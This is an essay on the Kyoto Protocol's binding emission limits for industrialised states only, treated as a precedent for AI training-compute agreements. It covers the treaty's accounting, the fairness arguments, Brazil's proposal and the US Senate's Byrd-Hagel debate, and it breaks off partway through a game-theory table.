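# The Kyoto Protocol's Limits on Industrialised States as a Precedent for AI Limits That Bind Only the Leaders

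## Whom the Kyoto Protocol bound, and to what

Governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, in December 1997. It put binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised states and none on those of developing states, including China and India. An agreement on artificial intelligence could take the same shape, because only a few states host the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most proposed limits would cap training compute, the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. Kyoto is the best-known treaty to bind only the leading states, so its record is the natural place to start when asking what would follow from an AI agreement that did the same. A limit is leader-only if it binds the leading states and has no date or rule by which others become bound. It is leader-first if it begins with the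 leading states but fixes when or how the others follow.

### The lists in the 1992 convention

The Protocol took its division of countries from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which dates from May 1992 and came into force in March 1994. Annex I of the Convention names the industrialised states (United Nations, 1992). They are the members of the OECD at the time, which were mostly rich market economies, and the economies of the former Soviet bloc. Including six states that joined the list in 1998, Annex I has forty states and the European Community. A shorter list, Annex II, leaves out the former Soviet bloc, and its members have a further duty to pay. The parties outside Annex I are the exempt states. Under Kyoto they had to write reports and carry out general duties, but they had no emission limit.

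The lists name states but set no level of income or emissions at which a state becomes bound or exempt. The parties had to review the lists by the end of 1998, but they could move a state only with its approval. An exempt state could also volunteer for the Annex I duties by sending a notice.

The lists rest on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. All states share a duty to act, but how much each owes depends on its contribution to the problem and its means. Under Article 3.1 of the convention, developed states therefore "should take the lead". The preamble explains that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, that emissions per person in developing countries were still fairly low, and that those countries' share of emissions would have to grow as they met their social and development needs. The duty to lead is fairly soft law,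 because Article 3 is a set of principles to guide the parties and uses the word "should".

Article 4 of the convention sets out the duties. Under Article 4.1, every party must keep an inventory of its emissions, run programmes to limit climate change, and report on both. Article 4.2 requires Annex I states alone to adopt policies that limit their emissions, with the aim of bringing them back to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. Wold, Hunter and Powers (2013), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, a chapter of a law textbook, point out that the convention created no legally binding obligation to reach the 1990 level, and that by 1995 few developed countries were going to come close to it.

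Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments also depends on whether developed countries deliver money and technology, and economic development and ending poverty remain the developing countries' first priorities. So when the Kyoto negotiations began, governments had already accepted by treaty that the rich states would move first and pay part of the others' costs.

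### The Berlin Mandate

The convention required the parties to review the Article 4.2 commitments at their first conference, which met in Berlin from 28 March to 7 April 1995. The parties found the commitments inadequate and adopted the Berlin Mandate, which opened talks on a new legal instrument. Negotiators were to set numerical limits for Annex I states within fixed periods, "such as 2005, 2010 and 2020", and "not introduce any new commitments" for developing states. Wold and colleagues reprint both instructions.

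All parties, including the United States, had made the exemption in the second instruction a term of the talks more than two and a half years before Kyoto, when no one had yet proposed a numerical limit. It was therefore not a last-minute concession to China or India. A group of developing countries had offered the first draft of the mandate, and the industrialised states had accepted it.

The parties still had to agree how much the industrialised states would cut. Wold and colleagues set out the opening positions. The Alliance of Small Island States wanted a cut of 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2005, and the European Union wanted 15 per cent by 2010. The G-77, the main bloc of developing states, proposed 35 per cent by 2020, a cut that its own members would not have had to make. Japan offered between 0 and 5 per cent. The United States did not announce its position until 22 October 1997,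 less than two months before the talks ended. It proposed a return to 1990 levels by 2008 to 2012, with unspecified cuts to follow. The US Senate had already passed the non-binding Byrd-Hagel resolution on 25 July 1997, which advised against signing any treaty that limited Annex I states without also limiting developing ones. Senator Robert Byrd later recalled the vote as 95 to 0 in the Congressional Record (1998).

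### The limits

Negotiators finished the Protocol on 11 December 1997. Article 3.1 required Annex I states to keep their emissions within individual limits, with the aim of bringing their combined total at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels in the years 2008 to 2012 (United Nations, 1997). Wold and colleagues put the average reduction at 5.2 per cent. The individual limits are in a second list, Annex B, and cover six gases or families of gases, including carbon dioxide and methane. The UNFCCC's *Targets for the first commitment period* lists the same limits as percentage changes.

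| Party | Limit, as % of base-year emissions | Change from base year |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (15 members) | 92 | −8% |
| United States | 93 | −7% |
| Japan | 94 | −6% |
| Canada | 94 | −6% |
| Russia | 100 | 0 |
| Australia | 108 | +8% |
| Iceland | 110 | +10% |

Three of these seven parties could emit as much as before or more, so a binding limit did not have to be a cut. The figures are what each government was willing to accept, and no formula in the Protocol would produce them. The United States first proposed a return to 1990 levels but accepted a limit 7 per cent below them, while the European Union asked for a 15 per cent cut and settled for 8.

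Article 4 of the Protocol allowed a group of states to pool their limits. The fifteen countries that were members of the European Union in 1997 took on the 8 per cent cut jointly and redistributed it among themselves. If the group missed its joint total, each member would be responsible for its own share.

Annex B lists the same parties as Annex I except Belarus and Turkey, which have no limit in Annex B. That leaves 38 states and the European Community. Penn State's *Rationale of UNFCCC and the Kyoto Protocol* gives the more common count of 37 states and the Community, which presumably excludes the United States because it signed the Protocol but never ratified it.

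Exempt states had duties too, though light ones. Article 10 covers all parties but, by its own terms, adds no new commitments for states outside Annex I. Parties were to improve the data behind their emission inventories, run and publish programmes against climate change, cooperate on research, training and the spread of clean technology, and describe what they had done in national reports. Annex II states had to meet the agreed full costs of the exempt states' inventories. Annex I states were checked more closely. Each needed a national system for estimating its emissions at least a year before the limits began, and had to file an annual inventory, which a team of outside experts reviewed. The Protocol has no such review for exempt states.

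Kyoto was a leader-only limit under the definitions given at the start. Article 3.9 required talks on later limits to begin at least seven years before the end of the first commitment period, by the end of 2005, but only on limits for Annex I states. No clause sets a year, an income or an emissions level at which an exempt state would take on a limit, and Article 21.7 forbids changing a state's entry in Annex B without its written consent. In the preamble to the 1992 Framework Convention, governments had used leader-first language, describing early action by developed countries as "a first step towards comprehensive response strategies". The negotiators at Kyoto, working under the Berlin Mandate, did not turn that language into a rule.

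### How the accounting worked

A limit in Annex B is a percentage of a state's emissions in a base year. For most states the base year is 1990, although former Soviet bloc states could choose another year or period, and any bound state could use 1995 for the industrial gases. The Protocol did not cap each year separately. Article 3.7 turns the percentage into one total for the whole commitment period, the span of years over which a state's emissions counted against its limit:

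total allowance = base-year emissions × percentage limit × 5

The yearly limit is multiplied by five because the first period ran for five years. The Protocol calls the total the state's "assigned amount" and divides it into units of one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another gas.

Take a state that emitted 100 tonnes in its base year and has a limit of 92 per cent. It receives 100 × 0.92 × 5 = 460 units. Suppose it then emits 100, 100, 96, 94 and 90 tonnes in the five years. That comes to 480 tonnes, so it is 20 units short, even though in the last year it was below 92. It must buy 20 units from somewhere. Had it emitted only 440 tonnes, it would have had 20 units to spare, and it could have sold them or kept them for the next period. At the end, according to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *The Treaty Compliance Challenge*, deciding whether a state had complied was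 simply a matter of setting its emissions over the five years against the units it held. (Tree planting and forest clearance since 1990 also counted, which made the sums less simple than this.)

There were three ways to find the missing 20.

Under Article 17 the state could buy units from another Annex B state, which is emissions trading in the ordinary sense. The buyer's allowance rises by 20 and the seller's falls by 20, so the combined total doesn't change. Russia and Ukraine, with limits of 100 per cent, were likely sellers because their emissions had fallen as their economies shrank after 1990. The unused units of such states are called surplus allowances or, pejoratively, "hot air".

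Under Article 6, an Annex I state could pay for a project that cut emissions in another Annex I state, such as repairing a leaking gas pipeline, and receive units for the reduction. This was usually called joint implementation. The host state gave up the units that the investor received, so the total number of units did not change.

The third route ran through the exempt states. Article 12 set up the Clean Development Mechanism, which let a bound state earn credits from projects in countries without a limit. It was meant to help bound states comply at lower cost and to support sustainable development in the host countries, and it was the only part of the Protocol that drew exempt states into the carbon market. Under Article 3.12 the credits add to the buyer's allowance, but nothing is subtracted from the host, which has no allowance. If our state buys 20 credits this way, the bound states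 together may emit 20 tonnes more than before. Global emissions stay the same only if the project prevented 20 tonnes, and that depends on a guess about what the host country would have emitted without it. Article 12 therefore admits only reductions "additional to any that would occur in the absence of the certified project activity". Article 6 has a similar test, but a host state with a limit loses units whenever it approves a bad project, whereas an exempt state has no units to lose.

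Under Articles 6 and 17, purchases were supposed to supplement action at home, and under Article 12 they could cover only "part" of a state's commitment. The Protocol does not specify how large that part could be.

### The penalty for a shortfall

The Kyoto negotiators left the penalties for later. Article 18 required the parties to devise procedures for dealing with states that broke their commitments. Any procedure with binding consequences would need an amendment to the Protocol, which would bind only the states that accepted it. The detailed rules came in the Marrakesh Accords of 2001, which provided for a compliance committee with one branch to give help and advice and another to enforce. According to UNFCCC documents, the parties again put off deciding the legal form of the rules.

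According to the UNFCCC summary, if a state ended the period with too few units, the enforcement branch deducted the shortfall, plus a further 30 per cent of the shortfall, from its next allowance. The state also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance and could not sell units until the branch reinstated it. In the worked example, a state that failed to buy its 20 units would lose 26 from the next period. If that period were also five years long with the same 92 per cent limit, the state's allowance would fall from 460 to 434.

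The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute counts the lack of any real enforcement mechanism among the Protocol's failures. That judgement looks right given how the penalties worked. A state that was short of units was a buyer, so a ban on selling had little effect on it. The deduction came out of a future allowance, which a state had only if it agreed in writing to a further limit. A state could also leave, because Article 27 allowed any party to withdraw on a year's notice once the Protocol had been in force for it for three years. Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect one year later, about two weeks before the end of the first commitment period.

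### Timeline, 1992 to 2020

- May 1992: governments adopt the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in New York; it opens for signature in Rio de Janeiro in June.
- 21 March 1994: the convention enters into force.
- April 1995: the parties adopt the Berlin Mandate.
- 25 July 1997: the US Senate passes the Byrd-Hagel resolution.
- 11 December 1997: the parties adopt the Kyoto Protocol.
- 16 March 1998: the Protocol opens for signature. The United States later signs but does not ratify.
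- 2001: the parties adopt the Marrakesh Accords, the detailed rules for trading and compliance.
- 16 February 2005: the Protocol enters into force, after ratification by at least 55 parties, among them Annex I states with at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.
- 2008 to 2012: first commitment period.
- December 2009: a conference in Copenhagen on what should follow 2012 ends with a non-binding accord.
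- 15 December 2012: Canada's withdrawal takes effect.
- Late 2012: the parties agree the Doha Amendment, which creates a second commitment period. Thirty-seven countries accept limits for it, by the count of Wold and colleagues, including the 27 members of the European Union, Australia, Norway and Switzerland.
- 2013 to 2020: second commitment period.
- December 2015: governments adopt the Paris Agreement, under which every party writes its own climate pledge.

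## The case for binding industrialised states first

In 1997 and 1998 the United States asked for "meaningful participation" by "key" developing countries, but never defined either word. According to Sari (2005), in *Developing Country Participation*, the G-77 and China answered that industrialised states should act first because they had emitted most of the greenhouse gases, and that developing economies were weak and had to grow. They argued that if poor states gave away their cheapest emissions cuts early, only expensive ones would be left when they later had to make their own. They also doubted that rich states would help, because those states had promised after the 1992 Rio summit to raise aid to 0.7 per cent of national income and had then let it fall.

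Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, had put the case more angrily in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). They called the idea that developing countries must share the blame for warming "an excellent example of environmental colonialism", in a passage that Sari quotes. Oceans and forests absorb part of what people emit, and Agarwal and Narain wanted to divide that capacity equally among everyone alive, which would have left India well within its share. India's negotiators also argued from emissions per person. But the argument also applies within countries. In *Back to Basics*, Agarwal put the duty to prevent warming on "all rich nations and all rich individuals", which would include a rich household in Delhi that a treaty listing states could not bind.

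### Contribution, capacity and need

The case for binding industrialised states first combines three arguments, and governments never settled which ones they had accepted. According to IISD's *Global Climate Change Governance*, governments disagreed in 1992 on whether developed countries should lead because of historical responsibility, greater capability, or both. Brazil had cited both reasons a year earlier, in a submission reprinted in the United Nations' *Set of informal papers provided by delegations* (1991).

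The philosopher Henry Shue did much to distinguish the arguments for binding industrialised states first. His 1999 article *Global environment and international inequality* bases the argument from contribution on the rule that people should clean up their own mess. Industrialisation made the North rich, while its damage to the atmosphere fell on everyone. Shue argues that a party that has gained by imposing burdens on others without their consent should take on extra burdens itself, at least enough to cancel the unfair advantage.

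The argument from capacity holds that when several parties must pay for a common effort, those with the most should normally pay the most, and at a higher rate, however they became rich. Shue imagines three parties with annual incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, where the poorest needs $750 a year to survive. A flat rate of one third would leave the richest with $6,000 and the poorest with $600, too little to live on, even though the richest would pay ten times as much as the poorest.

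A separate argument is based on need. Shue argues that people who lack the essentials of a decent life should not have to make sacrifices for a problem that worries people with far more than enough. He compares asking them to do so with asking a starving man to stop looking for food and help mend your roof, without promising him a meal.

The same concern lies behind the distinction in Shue (1993), *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions*. PTRG's *Prof Henry Shue* (2017), which reports a later talk, defines subsistence emissions as those people need to secure a basic living and luxury emissions as those above a minimally adequate level. On this view, a tonne from a family's only stove and a tonne from a second car are not morally equal, even though they warm the planet equally. Shue wanted to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels from being priced out of energy by carbon markets.

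Given that purpose, the argument from need may hold only for a time. Shue's later article, *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, accepts that non-carbon energy can now be as affordable and accessible as fossil fuel, so poor people may no longer need to emit to get the energy they need. Shue (2015), in *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably*, also criticises poor states' assumed licence to develop, as well as the denial of historical responsibility.

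### Brazil's 1997 proposal

Brazil proposed a formula for setting limits in a submission of May 1997, printed in UNFCCC's *Implementation of the Berlin Mandate* (1997). It would have cut the combined yearly emissions of Annex I states to 30 per cent below the 1990 level by 2020. Each state's share of the cut would have matched its share of the warming that the group had caused.

The calculation has two steps:

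concentration(t) = C × ∫ emissions(t′) × e^(−(t − t′)/τ) dt′

warming(t) = β × ∫ concentration(t′) dt′

C and β are constants that Brazil fitted to a standard climate model. The first line adds up past emissions, reducing each one as time passes. For carbon dioxide, the decay time τ is 140 years. The second line adds up the concentrations, because a gas traps heat for as long as it stays in the air. Early emissions therefore count for much more than later ones. Under these equations, a tonne released in 1900 would have caused nearly seven times as much warming by 1990 as a tonne released in 1980.

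By Brazil's figures, Annex I countries produced 75 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 but accounted for 79 per cent of the human-made concentration and 88 per cent of the warming.

A state that exceeded its ceiling had to either buy unused allowance from another Annex I state or pay into a clean development fund, at a rate equivalent to $10 per tonne of carbon. Exempt states could apply to the fund for climate projects, each up to a limit set by its share of the warming that exempt states had caused. Having caused more warming therefore increased a bound state's burden but raised the grant an exempt state could receive. Brazil defended this way of allocating grants as sending the money where cuts mattered most.

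The G-77 and China endorsed the fund. Industrialised states then turned it into the Clean Development Mechanism and, as Sari notes, dropped the link to penalties, so states would buy credits instead of paying fines. The formula was left out of the Protocol. The Kyoto conference sent it to the convention's technical body for advice, according to UNFCCC's *Scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal by Brazil* (1998). India Environment Portal's *A Brazilian Proposal* reports that when that body met in Bonn in June 1998, China backed the proposal, while the European Union, the United States, Switzerland and Australia questioned the data and Brazil's reconstruction of past emissions.

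They had a point. Brazil's country data began in 1950, so it fitted a growth curve to the years 1950 to 1973 and ran the curve backwards. It also counted only energy and cement, which left out forest clearance, a large source in Brazil itself. A later evaluation found that the method overstated the industrialised countries' contribution, as reported in edie's *climate proposal overestimates industrialised countries contribution to c02 increases*. The 88 per cent is probably too high, then. But Sari counts only the build-up of carbon dioxide from 1950 to 1990, which needs no backward curve, and still attributes 85 of 110 billion tonnes of carbon to industrialised states. (He puts their share at 82 per cent, though his own tonnages give 77.)

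### Where four large states stood

By Sari's count, the Annex I states had 20 per cent of the world's people in 1990 and produced 60 per cent of its emissions, six times as much per person as everyone else. Brazil put their share of emissions at 75 per cent, which would make it twelve times as much.

Group averages hide the cases that are hard to classify. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in 1990 were about 20 tonnes per person in the United States, 17 in Russia, 2 in China and less than 1 in India. The four countries rank in the same order by cumulative emissions. By contribution, therefore, Russia belonged with the United States.

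The capacity argument did not support binding Russia. Its economy shrank sharply in the 1990s, and the 1992 convention had not required it to provide funding. China and India were poor, with similar incomes per person, so capacity and need were both reasons to exempt them. When diplomats drew up the lists, all three arguments therefore led to the same conclusion about the United States, China and India, but they conflicted over Russia.

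The three grounds for exemption now give different results for China. Emissions per person are about 14 tonnes in the United States, 12 in Russia, between 8 and 9 in China and 2 in India. The order has not changed, but China has gone from about a tenth of the American level to more than half of it. China has also overtaken Russia to rank second in cumulative emissions, with roughly 15 per cent of the world total, against about a quarter for the United States, 7 per cent for Russia and between 3 and 4 per cent for India. China's income per person is more than double India's. India is still the clearest case for exemption on all three grounds. China's case rests mostly on its cumulative emissions per person, which remain far below those of the United States.

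The case never fitted some smaller states. In 2000 the three highest emitters per person were Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait, all of them rich and all exempt from Kyoto's limits. Sari finds that Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States had the highest cumulative emissions per person since 1850. Across countries, income accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in cumulative emissions per person (an R² of 0.59, on logarithmic scales) but only 37 per cent of the variation in a single year's emissions per person. Lists of states based on contribution and on capacity would overlap but not match.

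### Leading by example

Supporters also thought that asking industrialised states to act first would work better than asking everyone at once. Under the convention and the Berlin Mandate, as Sari reads them, governments would evaluate what industrialised states had done and then decide the next steps, including those of developing states. A rich state that cut first would show good faith to governments that had reasons to doubt it, and would pay for clean technology in its early, expensive years. It would also take away other governments' easiest excuse for inaction, that the states that caused the problem were not acting either.

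Binding the leaders first shows good faith only if they meet their limits. A leader that misses its limit, or refuses to accept one, again gives the followers an excuse not to act. When the Kyoto talks opened, few developed countries were on course to return their emissions to the 1990 level, so the followers had not seen much of an example.

The technology part of the case has better support. German subsidies created a large market for solar panels after 2000, Chinese manufacturers expanded to serve it, and panel prices fell by around nine tenths in the 2010s. Developing countries can now buy cheap solar power partly because German households paid higher prices for it earlier. But a government can subsidise solar panels without accepting an emission limit, so this supports having rich states spend first more than it supports binding them first.

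Leading also has a point only if someone follows. That favours a leader-first limit over the leader-only one that Kyoto set.

### Harm done in ignorance

Critics of the argument from contribution point out that nobody running a coal-fired factory in 1880 could have known what carbon dioxide would do. Shue replies that they are confusing responsibility with punishment. It would be unfair to demand double or triple damages for harm that nobody could foresee, but people are normally expected to put right what they broke by accident, and wanting someone else to do it treats that person as a servant.

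The factory owners are dead, however, and their great-grandchildren did not cause the damage. Shue answers that the living inherited the benefits. A child born in Belgium in 1975 could expect better medical care, food and schooling than a child born in Bangladesh that year, in large part because Belgium had industrialised. This is persuasive, but it makes the argument from contribution depend partly on capacity. If today's Belgians owe because they are still better off, then a country such as Russia, which polluted heavily but has little wealth left from it, owes less.

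Sari deals with this more simply by starting the count in 1950. He excludes about 50 billion tonnes of carbon that people had already added to the atmosphere, which he treats as the product of ignorance. Industrialised states still account for more than three quarters of the build-up to 1990, so the objection made little practical difference to the Kyoto negotiators. It matters more if the count starts later. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific advisory body, published its first report in 1990, after which no government could plead ignorance. Since then, China has emitted more carbon dioxide than the United States.

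### Past emissions and future ones

Another objection is that limits should apply where emissions are going to grow, because no treaty can undo past emissions. In the 1990s, forecasters expected that growth to be in developing countries.

Brazil answered with a scenario in which developing countries' yearly emissions would catch up with those of Annex I countries in 2037, but their contribution to warming would not catch up until 2162. (Another version of the same document, UNFCCC (1997), gives 2147.) Sari adds that there would be nothing extraordinary in 80 per cent of the world's people emitting more than the other 20 per cent.

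Developing countries' yearly emissions caught up with those of developed countries decades earlier than Brazil had forecast. According to IISD, developed countries accounted for only half of yearly greenhouse gas emissions by the early 2000s, although they were still responsible for three quarters of the cumulative total. IISD's figure covers more gases than Brazil's, so the two are not strictly comparable.

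Even with a perfect forecast, Brazil's reply would only have dealt with blame. Past emissions help determine who should pay, but where the cuts have to happen depends on where future emissions will come from. India can owe very little for past warming even though the emissions from its next power stations matter a great deal. Shue's conclusion is compatible with both facts because it is about money. He argues that rich states should bear the initial costs, and that people who lack essentials must still cooperate but should not pay for their own cooperation. A treaty could therefore have limited emissions in China and India and made the rich states pay, without violating any of his principles. The fairness arguments support exempting poorer states from the cost, but they support exempting them from the limit only if the rich states would not have paid. Given the rich states' record on aid,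 that was a reasonable assumption.

### The 2025 advisory opinion

On 23 July 2025, at the request of the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice issued a unanimous opinion on states' legal obligations on climate change. The opinion is not binding, but Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) points out that lawyers can now argue that a government breaches the law by failing to act.

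The International Court of Justice used common but differentiated responsibilities as a guide to interpreting states' obligations, according to *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a summary by ELAW, a network of environmental lawyers. The main application, the American Society of International Law reports, is that parties to the Paris Agreement must act with due diligence, in accordance with their differentiated responsibilities and their capabilities. A court can therefore expect more of the United States than of India, but India must still act because the duty of diligence falls on every party.

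The Paris Agreement also does not fix each country's responsibilities permanently. It applies the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities "in light of different national circumstances", and IISD cites the legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani for the view that responsibilities change as those circumstances do. The Kyoto lists, by contrast, kept China and India in the same group no matter how much their circumstances diverged.

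## The case against limits that exempt rising competitors

In the United States, the main objections to the Kyoto design predate the Protocol. On 25 July 1997 the Senate debated for two hours what kind of climate treaty the country should refuse to sign. The Congressional Record prints the speeches in *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). Senators argued that limits on industrialised states alone would push factories and jobs abroad, do little to slow warming, and treat Americans unfairly. Economists make a more general argument that a limit on some states gives the others a reason to stay outside it.

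### The text and the vote

The resolution came from Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Its final text, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), advises against signing any climate agreement, at Kyoto or later, that fails either of two tests.

The resolution sets two tests, and a treaty must pass both. The treaty may not impose new limits on Annex I states unless it also imposes "new specific scheduled commitments" to limit or reduce emissions on developing states, including China, "within the same compliance period". It also may not do "serious harm to the economy of the United States", so a treaty that bound China as tightly as the United States could still fail on cost. The resolution does not define serious harm or specify who would judge it, though it does ask for a detailed analysis of costs to accompany any treaty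 sent to the Senate.

When Byrd introduced the resolution on 12 June, 46 senators had put their names to it. By the day of the vote there were 65, and all 95 senators present voted in favour. The resolution had no legal force, and the United States later signed the Protocol. But a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, so the vote was a fair warning that the Senate would reject one that failed the resolution's tests.

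The vote took place five months before negotiators finished the text of the Kyoto Protocol, and the Senate never voted on the protocol itself. But people often describe the vote as a rejection of Kyoto. *Global Warming*, a resolution of the American teachers' union AFT, describes the Senate as "rejecting the Kyoto Protocol as presently written".

### What Byrd and Hagel each wanted

Binding China would not have answered several of Hagel's objections. He thought the need for a treaty was "questionable", and he told the Senate that scientists had not come close to showing that there was a problem. He also worried about sovereignty, asking whether an international agency would inspect American companies and shut them down, and what would happen to the armed forces, which burn a great deal of fuel.

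Byrd said he had seen droughts, floods and storms grow more erratic over his lifetime. He believed that human interference was probably part of the cause and that there was enough evidence to justify acting at once. He wanted a treaty, but said he would join in "stabbing it in the heart" if it came back from Kyoto with the developing countries "off the hook".

The two sponsors also disagreed about emissions trading. Hagel opposed it in any form, but Byrd thought American negotiators should explore it because buying credits from a country such as Russia could make a limit cheaper to meet.

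The other speakers were divided in much the same way. James Inhofe of Oklahoma, a sponsor of the resolution, promised to oppose ratification whatever happened. John Kerry of Massachusetts, who voted for the resolution without sponsoring it, complained that some of its supporters did not want any treaty. The 95 senators who voted for it agreed on a condition for signing but disagreed about whether they wanted that condition to be met.

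The same split had appeared a day earlier at a House hearing, printed as the House Committee on International Relations' *Global Climate Negotiations* (1998). Benjamin Gilman, the Republican chairman, supported binding cuts only if China was on the same timetable. His colleague Dana Rohrabacher called global warming "liberal clap-trap". Gilman also doubted that China would follow an American example, since it had broken undertakings on missiles and nuclear technology. But those broken undertakings are also a reason to doubt any Chinese promise to cut emissions, so they do little to support his demand for one.

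### Jobs and factories

The argument about jobs is that a limit makes coal, oil and gas more expensive in the countries that accept it. An aluminium smelter in Kentucky then pays more for power while a rival in an exempt country pays the same as before, so the owner moves production or loses customers. When Byrd introduced the resolution, he warned that developing countries would end up "harboring industrial fugitives" and said West Virginia had already lost too many jobs overseas (Congressional Record, *Senate Resolution 98*, 1997).

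Organised labour agreed with him. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had attacked the Berlin Mandate in a statement that NCPA, a free-market think tank, dates to 20 February 1997. Jeremy Brecher, a labour historian, quotes its complaint that governments made "a fundamental error" by exempting fast-growing countries such as China, Mexico, Brazil and Korea. Byrd used the same words on the Senate floor. The federation estimated that the treaty would eliminate between 1.25 and 1.5 million American jobs. Jerry Jasinowski, president of the National Association of Manufacturers, testified that millions of jobs would be lost as investment moved to developing countries, with little or no environmental benefit.

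Forecasts of job losses varied widely. One consultancy, Charles River Associates, expected 250,000, according to a newspaper article that Hagel put in the record. Wendell Ford of Kentucky cited up to 600,000 a year, and Trent Lott, the majority leader, cited a total of just under 2 million. The forecasters made these estimates before anyone had negotiated the treaty's limits. The White House had no figure of its own to offer in response because it had just abandoned its economic model.

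The most detailed evidence was an Argonne National Laboratory study, done for the Department of Energy, of petroleum refining, chemicals, paper, steel, aluminium and cement. Frank Murkowski of Alaska read out its findings. Over 15 to 30 years, developing countries could take between 20 and 30 per cent of America's basic chemical production, with the loss of 200,000 jobs. Steel output could fall by 30 per cent, and every primary aluminium plant in the country could close by 2010. Byrd found the study worrying but noted that it described a worst case. It also covered unusually energy-intensive industries, so it is weaker evidence about the economy as a whole.

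Some senators who voted yes gave reasons to expect less damage. Max Baucus of Montana recalled that trading in sulphur dioxide permits had cut acid rain at less than a tenth of the cost industry had predicted. John Chafee of Rhode Island pointed out that the United States exported $128 billion of goods a year to the European Union, more than ten times what it sold to China. Much of the foreign competition American firms faced would therefore come from companies that were also under a limit. European unions were far less alarmed by the same exemptions. Eurofound's *ETUC anticipates green job creation under Kyoto Protocol* reports that in March 1999 their confederation expected energy-saving measures to create jobs.

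### Whether cuts without China would achieve anything

Byrd told the Senate that China's coal consumption would grow by 111 per cent between 1995 and 2015, compared with 22 per cent in the United States, and that China would then burn 42 per cent of the world's coal. Several senators repeated a forecast that China's emissions would pass America's by 2015 (they did around 2006). Larry Craig of Idaho had a chart indicating that turning the entire United States into a forest would hardly change the concentration of greenhouse gases in 2100.

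All this shows that limits on rich states would not be enough, but not that they would be useless. However much coal China burns, a cut in Ohio leaves global emissions lower than they would otherwise be, unless the cut itself causes at least as many extra emissions elsewhere, an effect known as leakage. Ford claimed that developing countries would make up every tonne "and then some". The Argonne study only partly supports him. It found that a limit would mostly move output and emissions in the six industries abroad. But a country's houses, cars and most of its power stations cannot move abroad.

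Byrd's remarks on timing are stronger. China was about to build many power stations and factories. These last for decades, and cleaning up a dirty plant later costs more than building a clean one. An exemption during the construction boom would therefore determine a large part of China's emissions long after the exemption had ended. Jon Kyl of Arizona added that a dollar spent on pollution control would achieve more in a developing country. The G-77 had concluded from the same fact that poor states should wait.

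### Fairness

Byrd said that what was good for "the developed goose" should be good for "the developing gander", and that the time for pointing fingers about past emissions was over. Timothy Wirth, the under secretary of state in charge of the talks, had compared the world to a rowing boat in which America should pull a heavier oar at first. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky replied that a boat rowed like that goes in circles. Craig calculated that the United States would carry 48 per cent of the world's obligation to cut energy use, although by 2010 it would produce only about 20 per cent of emissions. Its share of the obligation was so high largely because the treaty exempted most states, and the United States was the biggest of those that remained.

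Some senators who voted yes still thought rich states should do more. Patty Murray of Washington said that developed countries had emitted more per person and could better afford the costs, and so should help others with money and technology. Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut wanted new commitments to reflect each country's historic responsibility.

The fairness complaint was strongest about exempt states that were no longer poor. The resolution names South Korea and Mexico among the exempt, and Hagel added Singapore. Mexico had joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, too late to affect the 1992 lists. Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico said there was "a world of difference" between South Korea and Gambia, which the lists treated alike.

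### A treaty that would have passed the first test

In his opening speech, Byrd said the Senate was "certainly not" insisting on identical levels of emissions. He said limits should depend on a country's level of development, and he did not want to choke off growth in Mexico or China. A developing state's first commitment could be "relatively modest, pacing upwards", with a specific goal to reach in a fixed time, perhaps five, seven or ten years. Bingaman and Chafee each asked him later whether developing states would have to accept the same commitments as Annex I states, and he told both no.

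Kerry said he understood from Byrd's staff that a country short of money or technology could take two, three, five years or longer to reach its goal, as long as it made a binding commitment by a definite date. Towards the end of the debate, he said that nothing in the resolution was inconsistent with the Berlin Mandate. Byrd replied that it was inconsistent, "and I intended to say that", and that a promise by developing countries merely to negotiate later was "simply unacceptable". Kerry then corrected himself. He conceded that the Senate was changing the approach to including developing states, and explained that he had been thinking of timetables and compliance.

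The test was therefore easier to meet than its reputation suggests, but it was still a real demand. The resolution's wording was "limit or reduce", so a developing state could have met it with a ceiling above its current emissions. For example, a country whose emissions were forecast to double by 2010 could have agreed to hold the increase to 80 per cent, which would have been a specific, scheduled commitment to limit emissions. Negotiators at Kyoto similarly set limits above base-year emissions for two rich states, Australia and Iceland.

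The Protocol failed the Byrd-Hagel resolution's test because it set no numerical targets for developing states. A treaty that bound the leading states first and the others later might have passed, depending on when the later limits began. If they began only in a second commitment period, the treaty would fail. If they began partway through the first, the result is unclear, because Byrd told Chafee that commitments should begin "during the same compliance period", which would allow it, but told Bingaman that they should begin "at the same time", which would not. The resolution also makes no exception for the poorest countries, so even Gambia would have needed some kind of target.

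Other senators read the test more strictly than Byrd did. Lott said developing nations would have to comply with "the same regulations at the same time", and Barbara Mikulski of Maryland thought developed and developing countries must share the burden equally. Kyl complained that the wording was too loose, because a treaty could put every country on one timetable and still give developing countries meaningless limits. If all 100 senators voted, 34 could block a treaty, so satisfying Byrd might not have been enough. American negotiators would also have had to persuade other governments to reopen the Berlin Mandate, and documents at the National Security Archive show that those governments strongly resisted.

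### Why a state might prefer to stay outside

The senators worried mostly about what an unequal treaty would do to the United States. Economists who study environmental treaties start with each country's choice of whether to join. No world government can force a country to join, so a treaty has to make joining better than staying out. Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that Kyoto gave states too little reason to join or to comply.

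In a simple example, two countries, A and B, each decide whether to limit their emissions. Each limit costs the country that adopts it 6 units and spares each country 4 units of climate damage.

| | B limits | B does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | A: 2, B: 2 | A: −2, B: 4 |
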